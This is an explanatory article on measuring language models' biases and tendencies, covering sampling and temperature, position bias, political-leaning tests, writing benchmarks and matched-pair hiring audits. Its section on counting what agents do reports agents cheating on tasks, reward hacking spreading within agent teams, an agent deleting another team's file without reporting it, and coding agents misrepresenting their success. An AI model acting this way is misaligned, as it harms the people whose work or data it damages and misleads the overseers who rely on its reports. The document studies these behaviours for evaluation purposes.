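# Inferring a language model's biases and tendencies from patterns in its answers

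## What a pattern of answers is and what it can show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It writes its answer to a prompt piece by piece, and may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Researchers, auditors and companies want to know what a particular model favours, avoids or assumes, such as whether it prefers some job applicants to others or leans to one side in politics. They usually ask the model many planned questions, record the answers and look for patterns. This resembles survey research, except that they can ask a model the same question thousands of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. Interpreting the results correctly requires some knowledge of how the model produces its answers.

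### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a score for every token. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A routine called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

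Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service assistant has four possible next tokens, one for each thing it might do. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At the ordinary setting the assistant would look up the customer's order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request in about two. A setting called temperature changes these odds by dividing every score before the softmax:

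| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. A percentage from repeated answers therefore describes a model together with its settings, and nobody can repeat the measurement unless the temperature was recorded.

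At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, which hides how strong a model's tendencies are. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both answer yes. Temperature zero also does not guarantee identical answers. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order changes the last digits. This can flip the choice when two tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these fluctuations on several kinds of processor and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the probabilities for a question with two defensible answers tend to fall. Answers can also change because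 a provider may put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

Small differences grow because the model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens already generated. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the decoder samples that chain too, so a different early token can lead to a different answer.

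Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and collected 100 answers from each model for each wording. Repeating the same request accounted for 34% of the variation in how many ideas an answer contained, while the choice of prompt accounted for 4%. For the originality of the ideas, repetition accounted for 11% and the prompt for 36%. Someone who took only one answer per prompt could not have separated the two effects, and would have attributed random differences between answers to the wording.

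### The two stages of training

The scores depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus of websites, books, news and forum posts. In post-training, developers adjust the weights using example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for success at tasks, until the model responds to requests the way they want. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, stress that the corpus mixes the outlooks of very different groups, and argue that post-training mostly reshapes style and format and leaves that mixture largely in place. If they are right, many of the patterns in a model's answers come from pretraining, though the answers alone don't show which ones.

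### Terms

A *tendency* is a regularity in what a model does across many prompts, whether or not it is harmful. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls this a propensity and contrasts it with a capability. More capability helps a model succeed at a task, whereas too much or too little of a tendency such as caution about risk can do damage.

*Bias* has a narrower meaning. It is a systematic shift in answers caused by some feature of the prompt. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this descriptive sense and distinguishes it from the normative sense of unfairness or discrimination. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, judged pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7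 percentage points more often. This is a bias in the descriptive sense, but the percentage doesn't show whether it wrongs anyone. Someone reading the model's explanations would usually have missed the bias, since the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

*Elicitation* means drawing out a tendency by giving a model planned prompts and recording its answers. The *instrument* is the combination of questions, wording, answer format and scoring rule. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score, and *validity* is the degree to which the score reflects what its users take it to measure. An instrument can have one without the other. For example, if a model always names whichever candidate comes first, a test that always puts the same candidate first will give the same score every time without measuring the model's preference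 between the candidates. Agreed methods for achieving either quality are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company asks a model to choose between two equally good candidates for a job, A and B, and its prompt describes A first. The company sends this prompt 100 times, each in a new conversation, and the model picks A 60 times.

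Luck could account for some of that lead. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the share in a sample and the share we would get by running the same prompt endlessly. For a share p in n independent answers, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 50% to about 70%. Intervals built this way contain the true share roughly 95 times in 100. So the model may strongly prefer A or hardly prefer it. A fair coin tossed 100 times splits 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. More answers narrow the interval, but slowly. The company would need 400 answers to halve the standard error.

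Now the company describes B first and changes nothing else. A's total falls to 40. In both orders the model has picked the first candidate 60 times, which makes 120 out of 200, with an interval from about 53 to 67. A has won exactly half. What looked like a preference for A was a preference for the first position. (The interval around A's 50% still runs from about 43 to 57, so a mild liking for one candidate could be hiding in there.)

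Real models can favour an option because of its position. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, and they chose the first-listed candidate in 63.5% of about 30,700 decisions. Those models are now old, but newer ones also have this bias, to varying degrees. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models compare pairs of summaries in both orders, with no option of a tie, and the models chose the same position both times for between 24% and 53% of the pairs. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social judgement, 12 of 15 models chose the two positions about equally often, and the other three leaned towards the second. Because the bias varies this much, no standard correction will work, and each study has to swap the order for its own models and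 task.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position affects choices mainly when the two options are close in value. Equally good candidates, like those in the example, seem the cleanest test of a preference, but they are also where position can have the most influence. A habit can also hide a preference as well as imitate one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that a model that always picks the first text will score 50% in a balanced test, however strongly it might favour one kind of text under better conditions.

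### What else could have produced the 60

Position belongs to a wider group of explanations, and any pattern of answers faces all of them.

| Explanation | In the example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the question | Something in A's record appeals to the model | Exchange the records, keep labels and order |
| Format of the answer | The model favours the first place, or the letter A | Swap the order, change the labels |
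| Supposed asker | The model fits its answer to what it takes the company to want | Vary who seems to be asking |
| Chance | Another 100 answers would split evenly | Collect more answers |

Labels alone can affect which option a model chooses. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose "Candidate A" 52.3% of the time. A model's preference for a particular answer word can have a much larger effect. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether an action was wise and then asked the question in reverse. Some mostly replied No both times, so a researcher who used only one wording would have judged them cautious or bold depending on the wording. Psychologists call this tendency to favor an answer regardless of the question a response bias. Trhlik and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic in which a model's choices between pairs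 of options also shifted substantially with who asked and how, though the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario.

### One prompt or many

If the company sends its original prompt 10,000 times, the interval shrinks to about one percentage point either side. The company then knows very precisely how the model answers that one prompt, with those two candidates, that job and that wording.

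Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Prediction noise comes from different answers to a fixed question, and averaging reduces it. Data noise comes from having drawn this set of questions and not another equally good set, and no amount of repetition touches it. The total variance is the sum of the two. To continue the invented case, let the model choose the first candidate 60% of the time on average over all hiring prompts, and let the rate for single prompts scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. The company can afford 100 answers, and wants to estimate the average:

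| How it spends 100 answers | Standard error for hiring prompts in general |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 times | 15.7 points |
| 10 prompts, 10 times each | 6.7 points |
| 100 prompts, once each | 4.9 points |

If the company applies the simple formula to the single prompt, it also gets a standard error of 4.9 points, but that figure is only for that prompt. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical guide from February 2026, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. It says evaluators often don't make clear which of the two they are reporting.

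The effect of a prompt's wording varies from case to case. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave a political questionnaire to models in several languages. GPT-3.5, an old model, shifted by 2.1 points on the economic scale under the official wording, but the shift disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the questions. By contrast, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that rewording changed fewer than 9% of three models' clinical decisions, compared with 3% when the same questions were simply repeated. Reversing the ethical point at issue changed many more. Some patterns do survive rewording, and researchers can identify them by testing reworded questions.

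### Three claims of increasing reach

The most modest claim is that a model *answers this way here*, meaning one version of the model, under known settings, on the prompts used. To support it, a tester needs to repeat the prompts enough times and swap any parts of the format that might be affecting the answers. The invented company can claim this much about first position.

Showing that a model behaves a certain way in general requires a range of questions, wordings and situations. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. They sometimes asked the bare question and sometimes had the model choose while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. For a given model and trait, changing the setting changed the choices significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. When asked the bare question,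 every model favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than it did on average, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline. Successful predictions support a general claim better than any single score does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models towards or away from tendencies such as risk aversion, estimated the strength of each tendency on one set of tasks, and used the estimates to predict behaviour on tasks they had held back.

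Even a perfectly general pattern in a model's answers doesn't show that the training data caused it. For example, a preference for the job candidate listed first could come partly from the model's design. Most language models are transformers, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this design by itself gives some positions more influence than others. In the small experiments of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the design favoured early positions, and positional patterns in the training data could add a bias of their own. Neither paper studied choices between job candidates, so applying their results to hiring is a guess, but the design remains a possible explanation. Rozado leaves open whether the preference he measured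 came from pretraining, post-training or something else. Identifying the cause takes evidence from outside the answers, such as the training documents or copies of a model that differ only in what their developers trained them on.

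## Choosing the questions and the form of the answer

Researchers measuring a tendency must first decide what to ask the model to do. Most studies ask it to agree or disagree with statements, decide concrete cases, write texts, or carry out tasks as an agent, which uses software tools and works through many steps on its own. Political leaning is a good running example because researchers have measured it in the first three ways and reached different conclusions, in one case about the same models.

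### Agree-or-disagree questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz available since 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The site converts the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10. The test takes little effort to run, nobody has to interpret the answers, and the result is easy to compare with earlier studies, most of which placed language models on the libertarian left.

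A single pass through the test is weak evidence. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the site's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a formula to the scores. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, compared with 43 for the social score, so each economic answer has a large effect. With this formula, purely random answers give an economic score with a standard deviation of about two points, so a model could easily land two points left of centre by luck.

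The layout of the form can distort a score more than chance can. A model that always picks the first option, normally "strongly disagree", gets 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks like marked authoritarianism. Debevc and colleagues removed this artefact by reversing the order of the answers, the letters attached to them, or both, and averaging the results. The model that always picks the first option then scores (0, 0), but so does a model that guesses, and so could one with moderate views. A score near the centre therefore doesn't show that a model is centrist. The smallest model in the study got the same score as a model whose answers don't depend on the propositions.

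Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, which are now old, in 14 languages. They sampled 300 versions of the test for each model, each combining a language with a particular introduction, instruction, layout, set of answer labels and order of options. Averaged over all versions, most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left. But the language, the instruction and the answer format each shifted the scores considerably, and the scores also shifted when the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option. If the researchers had used only one version, they would have attributed the effects of these choices to the model.

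Other evidence suggests that questionnaire results are much more stable. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Compass and two similar quizzes to seven models, with ten differently worded introductions. Differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variance in scores, and the wording for less than 2%. Both findings can be right, because Sakhawat and colleagues changed only the text in front of the propositions, and the wording's share of the variance depends partly on how far apart the models are. If wording moves every model by half a point and the models differ by five, their ranking hardly changes. A questionnaire may therefore be better at ranking models than at measuring one model's position.

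Sakhawat and colleagues also found a problem that rewording the questions can't fix. Across the models they tested, the Compass's social score had almost no correlation (0.03) with another quiz's measure of attitudes to authority, but a correlation of 0.72 with that quiz's measure of cultural progressivism, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So even if the social score is reliable, it has little validity as a measure of attitudes to authority.

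### Decisions about concrete cases

Researchers can instead give the model a specific decision and record what it chooses. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used both a questionnaire and a set of real votes, so readers can compare the two forms on the same models.

The questionnaire was Smartvote, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who agree with them. Its 75 questions for the 2023 election are about proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler put them to 72 models in German and kept 66, dropping the others mainly because they refused too many questions. The analysis used 67 questions, because the other eight were about dividing up a budget and didn't fit the method. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament.

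The four answers, from no to yes, counted as 0, 25, 75 and 100. Agreement between a model and a party was 100 × (1 − D/100²), where D is the average squared difference between their answers. On a single question, "yes" against "rather yes" lowers agreement by 6.25 points, and "yes" against "no" lowers it by 100. All 66 models fell within a small area to the left of parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. For eight leading models, Barmettler also calculated the rank correlation between how far right a party stands and how much the model agreed with it. The average was −0.77, which indicates a strong left lean.

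The votes were 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models, each from a different company, read text from the government's official booklet and answered yes or no. They did this in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and with three amounts of text: a summary, a summary with background, and the whole booklet, including the arguments on both sides. The main analysis used the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer for 98% of those, which left eight models.

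Barmettler compared the models' votes with the parties' official recommendations, and the left lean disappeared. The average correlation rose to +0.34, and most models now agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, while agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by 6. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict how far left it voted, though a test on eight models could have detected only a very strong link.

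Only two of the eight models can fairly be called change-averse. Grok 4.20 approved 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large approved 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals to move policy in a progressive direction and 94% of those to move it in a conservative direction. The other six models did not differ significantly from an even split between yes and no. The effect of language also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, while Mistral Large did so on 50%.

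Barmettler's preferred explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that grows cautious when it sees a specific bill will agree with them less, even if its views are no more right-wing. This is plausible, but Smartvote also proposes changes, and the two tests differ in other ways. Smartvote's questions came with arguments for and against, which the German summaries left out, and one test offered four answers while the other offered two. The models may also have remembered the results, since GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 98% of the time. Barmettler argues that memory couldn't explain the shift between parties, but a model that repeated known results would agree most with whichever parties were usually on the winning side, and those could well be the centre parties. The models did not do significantly worse on referenda held after their release, although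 some had as few as eight of these. The study shows that two reasonable tests can give opposite impressions of the same models, but it doesn't settle why.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a simpler experiment that isolates the effect of proposing a change. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo wrote policy dilemmas in two versions. In one version, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. In the other, the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The researchers used 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation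 depended on which chatbot was answering.

A set of questions that all propose change will therefore measure the model's caution as well as its politics. The remedy is to ask about each policy twice, once as something to introduce and once as something to abolish. In the same project, however, answers to questions about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of this effect.

### Writing tasks from realistic use

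Many more people ask chatbots to write something than to vote in a referendum. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from such writing requests. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, and used filters, hand labelling and GPT-4 to find about 32,100 that concerned political issues. Software grouped similar messages, and the researchers took 212 issues from the groups, such as the regulation of cryptocurrency.

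The researchers also picked out about 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing. Annotators replaced the issue in each one with a blank and removed any words that took a side, but kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a template for a "poeem" about any issue. This produced 3,916 different templates. Combining them with the 212 issues, each in a neutral, favourable and hostile version, gave 2.49 million prompts. The researchers ran about a quarter of these, five times each.

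Essays are harder to score than multiple-choice answers. Röttger and colleagues used a language model as a judge (an "LLM judge") to rate each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 500 texts by hand. They disagreed on only 14, and the judge mostly reproduced their labels. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never labelled support as opposition. All eight models in the study, which date from 2024, were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on at least 17 of 20 American issues.

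In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They put 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular voting-advice websites, into 77 translated templates, each in three versions. They sent each prompt once to each of six models, which made 148,302 requests in total. On the neutral prompts, OpenAI's GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, while Grok 4.3 more often wrote texts that argued only in favour. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), identifies Grok as the exception. For example, Grok's texts favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants,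 with a score of +1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero.

The study doesn't provide enough evidence for the "middle-ground" in its title. Its neutral prompts asked for texts on topics such as "why Sweden should adopt the euro", which sounds like a request for arguments in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok supported two opposed proposals, introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). Much of that support probably came from the wording. Grok consistently opposed the reforms, scoring −0.46 and +1.92. Testing pairs of opposed proposals like these is a simple way to distinguish a political leaning from a willingness to argue for whatever the prompt names.

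The party comparison has a weakness too. It scored each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2 but a balanced text as 0, so a model that balanced every text would come out nearest to the party with the fewest strong positions, whatever that party's politics. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not finished checking their LLM judge against human readers.

The way researchers write prompts can itself make a model's answers lean to one side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares 2,700 template prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real messages as examples. Both sets covered the same six political topics and included requests for information, opinions and writing. When the prompts were meant to be neutral, GPT-5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral for the templates and 0.07 points for the model-written prompts, on the same scale from −2 to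 +2. The gap was wider for information about climate change, where answers leaned towards the side calling for urgent action by 1.63 points for the templates and 0.39 for the model-written prompts.

Chalkidis traces the difference mainly to the phrases that filled the blanks. The same phrase has to fit every template grammatically, and the result may hint at a position. A template about "the Russian invasion", for instance, already sounds critical of Russia. One safeguard is to have people who don't know the intended stance label each prompt's stance, then drop or rewrite any prompt they think takes a side. In Chalkidis's test, human readers identified the intended stance much more reliably from the model-written prompts, and judged them about as likely as real messages to have been written by a person.

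None of this shows that the lower figure is correct. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the two methods, and there were too few real messages to use as a third set. Real messages are also often partisan (54 of the 97 that asked for an opinion on immigration already took a side), and models adapt to what askers seem to believe. A neutral prompt may therefore reveal a model's default but misrepresent the answers many users get.

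GPT-5.4 mini's texts were most one-sided when a user asked for help writing a one-sided piece, which mainly shows that it follows instructions. Chalkidis argues that requests for information or opinions reveal more of a model's own position.

### Counting what an agent does

Some tendencies can't be reliably inferred from a model's opinions or essays. A model may condemn cheating in an essay and still cheat at work, so testers give it a job, leave a shortcut open and count how often the model takes it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, included a test of this kind in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in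 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked last, in 62.8%. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

Counting acts measures the model's behaviour directly, which is a great advantage. But each scenario takes a lot of work to build, so there are few of them, and an average can hide large differences between them. A rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios out of 25 and never in the rest. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

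The rate also depends on the situation the testers set up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. The agents knew their work would be accepted if it passed certain visible tests. When they could see no earlier work by teammates, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. These models therefore have no single cheating rate, and a company that plans to run agents in teams should test them in teams.

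Testers can examine real work instead of staging tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Testers don't control the tasks in such records, however, so if one model does worse than another, its users may have given it harder jobs.

### Dividing a budget

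Collecting answers costs money, whatever the method. New prompts usually provide more information about a general tendency than repeats of the same prompt. With templates, a new prompt can introduce a new issue or a new wording, so the budget has to be divided among issues, wordings and repeats.

Take an invented case in which an analyst can afford 2,400 answers and wants to estimate a model's average score on the scale from −2 to +2. Suppose that scores differ between issues with a standard deviation of 0.8 and between templates with one of 0.3. Particular combinations of issue and template add 0.5, and repeating an identical prompt adds 0.6. If the analyst puts each of Q issues into each of T templates and runs every prompt R times, the variance of the average is

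0.8²/Q + 0.3²/T + 0.5²/(QT) + 0.6²/(QTR)

and the standard error is the square root of that.

| Issues | Templates | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1 | 24 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 100 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 24 | 1 | 0.10 |

Repeats reduce only the last term, which is already tiny. An easier mistake to make, shown in the second row, is using a single template, whose peculiarities will affect every answer however many issues the analyst adds. The best division depends on the four standard deviations, which are worth estimating in a small pilot with a few repeats. Good questions may also run out before the budget is spent. Barmettler found only 50 Swiss referenda in five years, and two of those were unusable. When no good questions are left, adding more wordings is usually the next best option.

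An average over several languages may not reflect the answers users get in any of them. Mistral Large approved 17% of the referendum proposals in German and 38% in Italian, and a Swiss user will usually want the figure for one language. It is better to choose the languages that matter and ask the same questions in each.

When there are too many combinations to run, the analyst can sample them. Debevc and colleagues had up to 134,400 combinations of language, wording and format for a single model. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small number of draws evenly over each feature's options, so 300 versions included each language about 21 times. This is enough to estimate each feature's average effect, but not every possible interaction between features.

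### A short procedure

Suppose a Swedish newspaper wants to know whether a chatbot favours one side when it helps voters write about politics. It could proceed as follows.

1. **State the tendency** in a form that the answers could contradict. "The chatbot is left-wing" is too vague. "When the user takes no side, it writes more favourably about the left bloc's proposals than about the right bloc's" can turn out false.
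2. **Name the population of prompts.** Here it is requests in Swedish for help with writing about the issues in this election. The newspaper should draw them from real messages where it can, include proposals that pull in opposite directions, and have readers check the supposedly neutral ones.
3. **Choose the form closest to the use in question.** For this newspaper that means writing tasks. For a website that fills in voting questionnaires with a model's help it would be the questionnaire, and for an agent that acts unsupervised it would be a count of its acts.
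4. **Fix the scoring rule before collecting any answers.** The rule should define each category, say how the newspaper will check the judge, and specify what happens to refusals and blank answers. Mistral Large approved 82% of the proposals it answered in Romansh, but it refused 42% of them, and counting those as votes against would bring its approval down to about 48%. An analyst who chooses between these figures after seeing them can choose the conclusion as well.

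## Testing whether one attribute changes a decision

If a model approves more White applicants than Black ones, differences in the applicants' records may explain the gap. To find out whether race itself matters, a tester has to keep the records the same and change only what signals race, usually the name. Comparing the model's decisions on two such applications is called a matched-pair audit. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers, and many audits of language models follow their designs closely.

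### Origins in labour economics

Some early American studies sent trained actors to job interviews in pairs, one White and one from a minority. But two actors always differ in more than race, and these actors knew the study's purpose, which may have affected their behavior. Written applications avoid both problems.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in reply to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They used Massachusetts birth records to find names that were much more common among one race, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people didn't recognise as Black. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants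 with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name increased callbacks by about as much as eight more years of experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also compared the responses to each advertisement. Of 1,323 employers, 1,166 treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Another 111 favoured the White applicants and 46 favoured the Black ones. Only these 157 employers show the direction of the bias, and the standard test for audits of language models likewise uses only the cases where the two groups were treated differently.

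Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 84,000 applications to 108 large companies, normally four pairs for each job. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with white names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so there was no significant average gap between men and women. In an audit of a model, too, an average gap near zero can hide biases that cancel out.

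A human recruiter would notice two identical résumés, so these researchers had to vary the applications and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. A model has no memory of separate conversations, so a tester can submit the same application in two conversations and change only the name.

### How the audit works on a model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and made up four base profiles for each, with an education and work history suited to the area and industry. They used the candidate's name as the cue, writing each profile once with a distinctively Black name and once with a distinctively White one, which made 24,024 matched pairs.

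The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview, answering only "yes" or "no". Each version of a candidate went into a separate conversation, so the model couldn't compare the two. The researchers set the temperature to zero and turned off reasoning before the answer in models that had this feature.

Most pairs got the same answer twice. These pairs don't affect the difference between the two groups. What matters is the discordant pairs, in which the model accepted one version and rejected the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the White-named version in 953 pairs and just the Black-named version in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

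(953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether such an uneven split could be due to luck. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. We would expect 698 in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is almost 14 standard deviations too high. The test is usually written with b and c for the two counts:

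(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186.

Luck alone would push this statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. (Subtracting 1 is a small correction because counts are whole numbers.) The same calculation for some of the other models gives very different results:

| Model | Only White-named accepted | Only Black-named accepted | Gap (White minus Black) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
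| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |

GPT-oss-120b had twice as many discordant pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo, but they split almost evenly. Gemma had the fewest, and they clearly favored Black-named candidates. So the number of decisions that change with the name doesn't measure racial bias. Some decisions may change because the model reacts to particular names, and some because it answers inconsistently even at temperature zero. To measure the inconsistency, a tester can submit some applications twice without changing them and count how often the answers differ.

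A gap in percentage points can also be misleading. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones. Gao and colleagues write that this gap is larger than a 1.6-point gap among human employers, but Kline and colleagues' main figure is 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's. Even these similar gaps are not closely comparable, because the human employers contacted only about 24% of applicants.

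### Related pairs and repeated tests

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but here four pairs shared each advertisement, and a model might react to names in the same way whenever it sees a particular job. If the four pairs always agreed, the study would have only 6,006 independent observations, and the correct standard error would be twice as large. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 advertisements at random, with repeats allowed, kept all four pairs for each, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

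For GPT-3.5-turbo the interval ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The simple formula for independent pairs gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering by advertisement made no real difference here. Pairs may also be dependent because the same names are reused. If a model rates one name lower for a reason unrelated to race, many pairs will be affected, and the intervals don't allow for this. A tester can check for it by leaving out each name in turn and recalculating the gap.

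Another problem is the number of tests. If 14 models are all unbiased and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each model must reach a p-value below 0.05/14 = 0.0036. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.)

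Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black-named candidates before this correction and seven did after it. The two that were no longer significant were Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041). None of the 13 significantly favoured White-named candidates. The results by gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

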